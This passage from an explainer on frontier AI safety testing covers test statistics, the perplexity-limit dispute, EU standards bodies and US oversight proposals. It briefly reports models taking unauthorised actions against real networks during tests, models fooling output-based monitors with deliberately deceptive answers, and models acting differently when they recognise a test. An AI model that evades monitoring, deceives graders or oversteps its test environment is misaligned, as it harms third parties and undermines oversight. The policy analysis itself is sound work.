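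Changing the computing budget alone can reverse the ranking on this score. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92 per cent and Gemini 4 Neon 86 per cent. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 18 to 20 points lower, while Gemini 4 Neon stayed at about 87 per cent. A regulator who tested both models only at low effort would therefore conclude that Gemini 4 Neon was more reliable.

Refusals also affected the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6 per cent of the time, although the questions were harmless. It scored 63.0 per cent with refusals counted as failures, and would have scored 67.4 per cent without that penalty. In a test of dangerous abilities, refusals would make the model look safer.

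The grader was an AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model from another company reviewed the answers it had rejected and judged about 3 per cent of them possibly correct. This suggests that the grader rejected few correct answers, but the check couldn't reveal wrong answers that it had accepted.

Published safety claims rarely come with enough detail to check these conditions. To rerun a test behind a claim such as "our model refuses 94 per cent of harmful prompts", an outsider needs the prompts, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) say that developers typically leave out some of these details. They also cite Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that measurement choices often explain why one attack on a model's safeguards seems to work better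 than another.

Governments have run into the same difficulty. In November 2024, the international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test AI, held its first joint testing exercise. Experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore led tests of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They reported that seemingly minor differences in method could affect the results, even though everyone was testing the same model. Later exercises tested AI agents, including on cybersecurity tasks.

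### One success, or success every time

The right number of attempts depends on what the test is for. An attacker needs to get in only once. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a network on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 5 per cent for one try, 40 per cent for ten and 92 per cent for fifty. Two developers could therefore report very different results for the same model if one reports single tries and the other reports the best of fifty.

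A safeguard has to work every time. If it stops 99.9 per cent of attempts and an attacker tries 1,000 different wordings, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

*Humanity's First Exam* shows that models can score much lower when a test requires consistent success rather than a single correct answer. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when all 16 answers in a family had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

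Testers cannot calculate the stricter score from the single-try score, so they have to repeat the trials. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have scored 16 out of 16 in about 70 per cent of families (0.978^16). It did so in 92 per cent, because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions.

Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of a panel of somewhat older models had failed, so their results don't show how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. A person working alone answered the original question in each family correctly 91 per cent of the time.

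Standards should count a test of a dangerous ability as solved if any one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds, and should count a safeguard as sound only if it holds on every attempt.

### How much of a result is chance

Suppose testers ask a model for help with an attack *n* times and its safeguards never fail. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

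A thousand trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent. A service that receives a million dangerous requests a year could pass such a test and still help with 3,000 of them. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 to rule out the same rate.

The trials also have to be independent. Testers might reach 30,000 by sending 300 requests 100 times each, but repeating them won't reveal a weakness to any other request. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. Testers need new questions to find more of the consistent mistakes, because repetition only helps find the occasional ones. The bound also assumes that a model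 behaves the same in use as in testing, but models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

Comparisons between models have a similar problem. Suppose A's model breaks into 60 per cent of the 500 practice networks and B's into 64 per cent. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6 × 0.4/500 + 0.64 × 0.36/500), or about 3.1 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2 to 10 points. If the two models were equally capable, a gap of 4 points or more would still appear about one time in five. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of this size, testers would need about 2,300 networks.

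Comparing the two models on each network can give a clearer result than comparing their totals, without requiring more networks. Suppose that both models succeed on 280 networks, only A's on another 20 and only B's on another 40. The totals are 300 and 320, or 60 and 64 per cent. B's model succeeded on 40 of the 60 networks where the results differed, which would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred. If the results had instead differed on 180 networks, with B's model succeeding on 100 and A's on 80, the totals would be the same but the gap could easily be due to chance. A common standard should therefore require developers to give the assessor their result on every task as well as the total.

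Bean and colleagues found that only 16 per cent of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

### From a score to a pass mark

The last step is to decide what score is too high. Developers set the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks in advance, as the Frontier Model Forum explains. The timing matters because developers who have already finished an expensive model may be tempted to find a reason why it is just within the limit.

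Suppose the limit is 62 per cent of the practice networks. Developer A's model passes with 60 per cent and developer B's fails with 64, although the difference may well be chance. A's true rate is between about 56 and 64 per cent, and B's is between about 60 and 68. Both models fail if developers must show that their models are below the limit, and both pass if the regulator must show that a model is above it. Either rule changes one of the two verdicts, so the standard should specify which rule applies as well as the limit.

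The test can't determine where to set the threshold. That depends on how often a model that breaks into 62 per cent of practice networks would help a criminal break into a real hospital's network, and on how much of that risk society will accept. Trials with novices can help estimate how often this would happen, but how much risk to accept is a political decision.

### The dispute over a single yardstick

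Because tests like these are slow, expensive and soon out of date, some people would like a simpler measure that works for every developer. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued for perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better on both measures.

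Pachocki believes that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mostly make use of it. Progress in prediction should therefore be a warning sign of new abilities that nobody has thought to test for. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI wants common limits based on perplexity and other measurements.

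Perplexity has advantages over the practice networks. It has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Developers can also measure it before the later stages of training, while changing course is still cheaper. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it "a natural metric to track" (quoted by the blogger thezvi, 2026, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

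Reported loss isn't yet comparable between companies. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130, but one company splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 200, the first reports a loss of 1.0 per token and the second 0.65. Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would fix this, but the companies also use different texts. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December, it warned that only the shapes of the two companies' curves could be compared, not their heights. Using a shared set of texts would solve the problem of different texts, provided no developer had trained on them.

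In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed OpenAI's figures and agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve problems and write code from feedback on its attempts. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

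凤凰网 also reports two further objections from Kaplan. Developers could change their training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside. A limit would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

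Outside evidence supports the first objection. thezvi reads OpenAI's own graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open-weight reasoning models on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates that scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

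These are strong reasons not to use perplexity alone as a pass mark, but they are weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. A sudden fall in loss could be a good reason to test a model more thoroughly, even if no particular level of loss is dangerous. But loss doesn't measure specific dangers, such as how many hospitals the model could break into.

Kaplan would also track overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers people worry about, but each would need its own tasks, elicitation and grader. Developers would therefore have to agree on all the conditions that a single measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

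### When testing causes the harm

A serious cyber test gives attack tools and plenty of computing power to a capable model that won't refuse to use them. If the practice networks are not fully isolated, the model may attack someone's real network. This happened in Anthropic's four reported cases with Claude. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported 19 unauthorised actions in testing.

Cutting the test off from the internet is an obvious precaution, but it may make a model score lower than it would in real use, where an attacker's model could look things up and download software. Developers that isolate their tests differently would also get scores that can't be compared. A common procedure would therefore have to specify the tasks, how the test is isolated, who monitors it, and when they must stop it.

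Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could carry out an attack using a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests, and that testers who learn how to get past a model's safeguards could leak the method. They suggest precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who did what, and access only to what each tester needs. The tasks also need protection, since a good set of practice break-ins with solutions would help train a model to carry out attacks.

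### Dangers without an accepted test

Cyberattacks suit this kind of testing because the tasks can closely resemble real attacks and a program can check the result. Biological weapons are harder to test for because testers can't let novices build one. They have to stop at a simulation and argue about how much the missing steps matter.

Loss of control is even harder to test for, because experts don't agree on how it would happen. A model would need both the ability to escape supervision and some tendency to do so. Testers can test the ability with tasks such as completing a forbidden action without a monitor noticing. But the tendency might appear only in rare situations that nobody has thought to set up, and 30,000 trials without a failure in ordinary situations would reveal little about those. Grading is also difficult when a model may be dishonest. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments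 by Panfilov and colleagues in which models gave deliberately deceptive answers that fooled every output-based monitor.

There is no agreed test for how much a model speeds up AI research either, although this is important and Kaplan wants to track it. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

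Some harms could come from the combined use of many AI systems, for example if millions of people come to rely on chatbots for political news, or thousands of companies' AI agents start trading with one another. Each model might pass every test that its developer could run before release. Detecting such harms would take studies after release, and it is unclear which developer should fail if the results are bad.

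## How standards bodies write a standard

For most products, a standards body decides details such as how many trials a test needs and what counts as a pass. These bodies, many of them private, write and revise standards under fixed procedures. The EU has relied on them for part of its AI Act, so there is now some evidence of how well their methods suit AI.

### The main organisations

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is an association of national standards bodies, with one member per country. It writes AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which has a similar structure. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, produced ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

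CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts. Their members are the national bodies of 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. In June 2021 the two organizations set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, and Danish Standards provides its secretariat.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency in the Commerce Department, publishes measurements and guidance but has no power to regulate companies. Private bodies write most formal standards in the United States, often with NIST staff on their committees.

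### From proposal to publication

An ISO standard usually goes through these steps:

1. Someone, often a national body, proposes a standard. The committee's members vote on whether to start, and several of them must promise to supply experts.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The committee comments, and the group revises the draft until the committee's leaders judge that there is consensus.
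4. In the *enquiry*, each national body collects comments at home and votes on the draft.
5. The working group responds to the comments. If it makes technical changes, the national bodies vote again on the final text.
6. ISO publishes the standard. At least every five years, members decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

The experts come from companies, universities, public authorities and campaign groups, but only national bodies vote on the finished text. Each national body usually has a "mirror committee", where interested people in that country agree on its position. An engineer at a chatbot company could therefore help write a clause in the working group and then help decide how Germany votes on it.

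In an ISO enquiry, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose 30 participating members vote and nobody else does. Twenty votes in favour would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the ten votes against would be more than a quarter, so the draft needs 23 votes in favour to pass.

In international standards work, *consensus* means general agreement, without sustained opposition from any important group on a substantial issue, after an effort to reconcile the different views. It doesn't require unanimity, so a single company can't veto a standard by holding out, but a persistent group with enough experts can delay one for a long time.

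CEN and CENELEC also hold an enquiry, normally followed by a formal vote and ratification. Larger countries' votes count for more. Every member must then adopt the standard unchanged as a national standard. The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, is therefore also an Estonian standard, as EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026) shows.

NIST can publish its own guidance without a vote. Its AI Risk Management Framework took 18 months, from a public request for ideas in July 2021, through two drafts in 2022, to the final text in January 2023. NIST decided which comments to accept, which made the work faster but gave critics no formal way to block the result. The framework is voluntary and has no pass marks.

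### How a voluntary standard gets legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have set general requirements and left the technical details to standards. A standard that CEN and CENELEC write for this purpose at the European Commission's request is called a *harmonised standard*. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The citation creates a *presumption of conformity*. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act requires it to have a quality management system, which is a set of procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring its product. The company may create its own system and try to convince the authorities that it is good enough. If it follows the cited standard instead, the authorities must presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers, and the European Commission explains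 that the burden is then on them to prove otherwise. The standard is still voluntary, but a company that ignores it faces more work and legal risk.

EN 18286 is the standard for this quality management system. CEN and CENELEC needed more than three years to get it from request to citation.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for AI standards by April 2025 |
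| April–June 2025 | The Commission issues a new request and moves the deadline to August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC release the draft of EN 18286 for enquiry |
| June 2026 | They approve the standard |
| July 2026 | They publish it |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal cites it |

Sources disagree about when the last steps happened. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, dates the adoption to 12 July, but CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) places the approval in June. A catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 4 August as the publication date, but on 30 July CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already described the standard as published. The citation came in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 14 October. The Commission announced it five days later, according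 to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

The European Commission considered citing ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard, which might have been quicker than developing a new one. It decided the standard was unsuitable because its purpose and idea of risk differed from those of the AI Act. The Commission called these differences "foundational" in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Roughly, ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in pursuit of its own objectives, while the Act aims to protect other people's health, safety and rights. For example, if hiring software wrongly rejects disabled applicants, a company using ISO/IEC 42001 might record the risk of a lawsuit, whereas the Act is concerned with the applicants.

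### Why it took so long

Getting the draft ready for enquiry took 29 of the 41 months between the request and the citation. In a presentation to EU governments, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the Danish secretariat said this was because the subject was new and complex, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never written a standard before. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and, according to the European Commission, found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

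CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. A draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote, but comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version of the standard.

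The small drafting group addresses the main cause of delay. Skipping the formal vote saves less time and can let a known flaw into the published standard. For example, if a consumer group points out during the enquiry that a clause would let companies delete important records, but enough countries vote yes anyway, the clause is published. Once the Official Journal cites the standard, companies can rely on it until a new version appears. CEN-CENELEC call the measure temporary and stress that the enquiry remains open to everyone. It is unclear whether EN 18286 itself skipped the formal vote, because the CEN catalogue records that a vote closed on 11 June 2026 but not whether it was a separate formal vote.

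In July 2026, partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The preamble to the EU's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards as one reason complying had become a heavier burden than expected.

### A risk standard with no risk limit

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228 ("pr" means provisional), is closer to the kind of safety standard that campaigners want. CEN and CENELEC released it for enquiry in May 2026, seven months after EN 18286.

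CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) would require a provider to identify how its AI system could cause harm and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The provider would then have to reduce the risks, test whether its measures work, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft requires "objective criteria" for that decision but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

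Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. One decides that wrongly rejecting 1 per cent of qualified applicants is acceptable, and the other accepts 5 per cent. Both might satisfy the same standard with these different pass marks, if each has followed the process and can justify its criteria.

JTC 21 has a good reason to let each provider set its own limit. It is writing for every sector at once, and an error rate that is tolerable in hiring software may be intolerable in software that controls a power station. But in its checklist for reviewing standards, the Commission asks for reproducible tests and requirements clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard without set limits will have difficulty meeting those criteria unless other standards supply limits for particular uses.

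The drafts also depend on one another. prEN 18228 requires compliance with parts of another unfinished document, which covers logging and human oversight. A delay to one can delay others, or force the committee to publish a standard that refers to a text nobody can comply with yet.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

EN 18286 and prEN 18228 are meant for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. The AI Act covers such a system even if a company builds it only for its own use. But the Commission has not asked for a standard on what capabilities a frontier model may have. A company could fully follow EN 18286 when it builds hiring software on top of a chatbot without anyone learning whether the underlying model can help with a cyberattack.

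For general-purpose models, the EU used a code of practice. The AI Act lets developers rely on such a code to show that they meet their duties until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission's AI Office organised the work, and 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. More than a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups commented.

The work began on 30 September 2024. After three drafts, the experts delivered the final code on 10 July 2025. This was two months after the legal deadline but three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models took effect.

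Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

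The code took less time to produce than EN 18286, mainly because a small group wrote it and did not need to win a vote among national bodies. But it has less legal force. Although the European Commission has endorsed the code, following it does not create the presumption of conformity that comes from following a cited harmonised standard.

Some of the wording also needed more work. One commitment requires developers to allocate four responsibilities for severe risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking that the arrangements work. More than 15 months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still clarifying how developers should interpret this commitment, and offered them a checklist. Nine months of work produced a common text but no common pass mark, because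 the code leaves each developer to define how much risk is acceptable, much as prEN 18228 does.

### Are standards bodies neutral?

Governments often hand work to standards bodies because they seem independent of politics and of any single company. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, disputes that JTC 21 is independent. In January 2025 it found that 55 per cent of the 143 committee members it counted represented companies or consultancies.

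The committee's own survey of its members, which a task group sent out in March 2025, seems to contradict this. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

Both figures could be right. Suppose 40 of 100 experts work for companies, 15 are self-employed consultants, and 45 come from universities, public authorities and campaign groups. Business then has 55 per cent of the seats if consultants count as business, and 40 per cent if they count as independent. It would be more useful to know who pays the consultants, which neither figure shows. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

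Numbers are also a poor measure of influence. An association of small businesses leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for both EN 18286 and prEN 18228, and a trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The European consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. Environmental organisations also have a representative, who seems mostly to observe.

Taking part costs money even when there is no fee, because somebody has to pay for the expert's time. An expert who gave one day a week to EN 18286 from the request to publication would have spent about 165 working days on it. A large AI company can afford several such experts. It can also join mirror committees in several countries through its subsidiaries, which a small charity cannot do.

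The EU pays part of the costs for others. Its grants average about €1.65 million a year for the small-business association, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition and €366,000 for the trade unions. These grants must cover work on standards of every kind, from toys to machinery. A Commission evaluation found that EU funding offset most of these organisations' costs, but that the length and expense of the work still made it hard for them to contribute to international standards.

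The Commission also defends industry's large role, arguing that writing technical specifications takes technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the result. This is a fair reason to include them, since many of the people who know how to test or monitor an AI system work for companies that sell one. But those companies also gain from clauses that are vague or that describe what they already do, and their expertise doesn't justify keeping the list of participants private.

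In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests on the committees. It based its legal argument on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them.

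The European Commission replied in February 2026 that its rules for expert groups were unsuitable for JTC 21, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good objection to the ban, but not to publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody. On publication, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

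The Commission also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal. In its view, the 2024 ruling gives the public no right to see drafts or minutes, and releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public has a right to see minutes and lists of participants.

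On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of their work. She also made several suggestions and encouraged it to press them for more openness. The decision is reassuring about the Commission's conduct, but she was not judging whether any particular standard favours industry. Counting committee members doesn't settle that either. Someone would have to compare the drafts to see whose amendments survived, which is difficult while the working documents are confidential.

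Access to finished standards is also a problem, because national bodies sell them to help fund the system. CEN and CENELEC therefore restrict copying, although they accept that the 2024 ruling limits these restrictions. The ruling should help people read EN 18286 now that the Official Journal has cited it. Anyone could comment on the draft during the earlier enquiry, but by then the experts had already spent 29 months deciding what to include.

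### Keeping up with new models

When the Commission made its first request in May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was two months old. By November 2026, a month after the citation, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer that releases a major model every six months would release about seven in the time it took to produce EN 18286.

Slow publication matters little for requirements that make sense for any model, such as a duty to record changes, investigate accidents or name a responsible manager, but it matters a great deal for tests. GPT-4 came out less than three years after GPT-3 and scored almost twice as high on the MMLU exam. If a committee had chosen a pass mark to suit GPT-3 and then taken 41 months to publish it, the test would have been nearly useless by the time it came out.

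Governments can write the text themselves when a committee is late. The AI Act allows the Commission to adopt *common specifications*, which also create a presumption of conformity. In February the Commission had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. According to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), the Commission has since proposed a new law on standardisation that gives common specifications a larger role and adds requirements on transparency and access. Adach, who writes for the open-source group OpenForum Europe, welcomes the proposal and lists slow adaptation to software among the current system's weaknesses. Parliament and national governments still have to approve the proposal.

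Common specifications would help most when a committee is deadlocked. Writing them would still require technical knowledge, so the Commission would have to consult many of the same experts. The possibility of common specifications may be useful even if the Commission never adopts any, because committee members who stall risk losing control of the text.

Standards bodies can also publish interim documents. Both ISO and CEN issue *technical specifications*, which need less agreement than a full standard and come up for review after three years. They suit a test that researchers expect to improve, although three years is still a long time in AI. NIST has been trying to shorten the drafting stage. In 2025 it began preparing "zero drafts", early texts based on public comments, which it passes to standards bodies so their experts don't have to start from nothing. Faster drafting could save more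 time than skipping a vote, if the delays to EN 18286 are typical.

The most promising remedy is probably to keep the duties stable and update the tests separately. A standard could require developers to measure whether a model helps with cyberattacks, using the current version of a named test. Standards can already do this through undated references, which, as CEN-CENELEC explain in the risk management draft, point to the latest edition of another document, while dated references point to a particular edition. If the cyber test became too easy, its maintainers could replace the tasks without revising the whole standard.

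The difficulty is legal as much as technical. The Commission reviews a standard before the citation gives it legal effect. If the standard contained an undated reference to a test, whoever maintained the test could change what companies had to do without any such review. A model that had complied might suddenly fail because the new tasks were harder. The law could require a public authority to approve each new version quickly and give developers a fixed period to adjust. Somebody would still have to write the new tasks, keep them secret and replace them when they leaked, and a committee that needs months to gather comments from 34 countries is badly placed to do that.

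## Who should set the tests

A government office, a body run by the AI companies, or an industry body that answers to a government agency could write and update the tests. The United States already has a government office that tests models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body, although they first wanted one with federal oversight.

The same questions apply to each arrangement: who pays, who has the expertise, who can compel developers to take part, who can see the rules, and who hears appeals. Suppose a developer's new model breaks into 64 per cent of the practice networks in a cyber test, where the limit is 62 per cent. If the developer thinks the testers made mistakes and wants to release the model next week, its options depend on who set the test.

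### Government testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a taxpayer-funded part of NIST, tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes building a future regulator around CAISI because it already has the core expertise. But CAISI depends on developers' cooperation. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Two of the three writers are former AI officials at the National Security Agency and NIST.

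President Trump's executive order of June 2026 kept testing voluntary. It called for a framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The framework followed in August, but the administration has not published it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it in November. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. If it does, the government may get the least warning about these models, which nobody can recall after release.

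Although testing was voluntary, the government could still block a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, a power meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The models returned on 1 July. The White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6. Thomas reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

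The developer with the 64 per cent score could legally release its model, since no law requires it to pass the test. The government might then use export controls against the developer, which would have no published pass mark to cite and no dedicated body to hear its appeal. The developer could sue, but American courts are usually reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security.

The test tasks have to stay secret, because a model could learn from them how to carry out attacks or how to pass. That isn't a reason to hide the pass mark, the number of attempts or the name of the official who decides.

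Test results are harder to disclose than rules because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network may be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest three levels of disclosure. In the example, the public would learn that the model exceeded the limit, the developer would learn where and how often, and only people with security clearance would see the most dangerous techniques. Nguyen and colleagues want officials to settle these levels before the first classified finding, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits.

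A government that can block a model without a published standard can treat two equally dangerous models differently. It might be lenient with a company whose chief executive supports the president, or harsh with one that has criticised him. Outsiders have no standard to check the decision against, which is a problem whether or not such favouritism occurred in June.

Moving the tests to an independent agency used to be the standard remedy. Thomas argues that this would now achieve less because the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. He concludes that the stance of any supervising agency will depend on which party is in power, wherever the agency sits in the government.

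Defenders of discretion can reply that a model might turn out to have a dangerous ability that no existing test covers, and a government allowed to act only on failed tests could not respond in time. Elected officials, unlike a company's safety team, are also accountable to voters. These are good reasons for an emergency power, but not for an unlimited one. A law could require the government to give written reasons for an emergency order within a few days, and have the order expire after a month unless a court extended it.

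### Proposals for a federal law

Several proposals would replace this improvised arrangement with legislation. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would give the task to a civilian agency. Such an agency could probably be more open than an intelligence service, though it would still need staff with security clearances to test for cyber and biological dangers. Under the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, private auditors could check whether a developer had met the government's pass mark but could not help set it.

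Anthropic published a framework in June under which the government, or private testers it authorised, could block a release. It would apply only to companies above certain financial thresholds. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Dario Amodei's idea to the Federal Aviation Administration, because the agency overseeing AI would have the power to block releases "from Day 1". Aviation regulators also delegate some inspections to approved private people. The developer in the example could not release its model next week, but it would know who had stopped it and under which law.

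OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, also appeared in June and calls for a lasting federal framework in place of voluntary commitments and individual company policies. According to a commentary of the same title by the Institute for Security + Technology, the blueprint would write the main ideas of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois into federal law, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". It would also give CAISI a central role. In September OpenAI asked the US government to lead a push for global standards as well, particularly for AI systems that improve themselves.

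Both companies therefore wanted the federal government to have a role before they began planning their own body. Their requests may have been sincere, tactical or both. A company that expects regulation anyway has good reason to propose rules it can accept, and a single federal law would be easier to follow than a different one in every state. But Anthropic asked for a regulator that could block the company's releases, which would be a strange request if it only wanted to avoid supervision.

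### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the draft stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved.

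OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that the company had been discussing AI safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

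李 lists four main tasks for it:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

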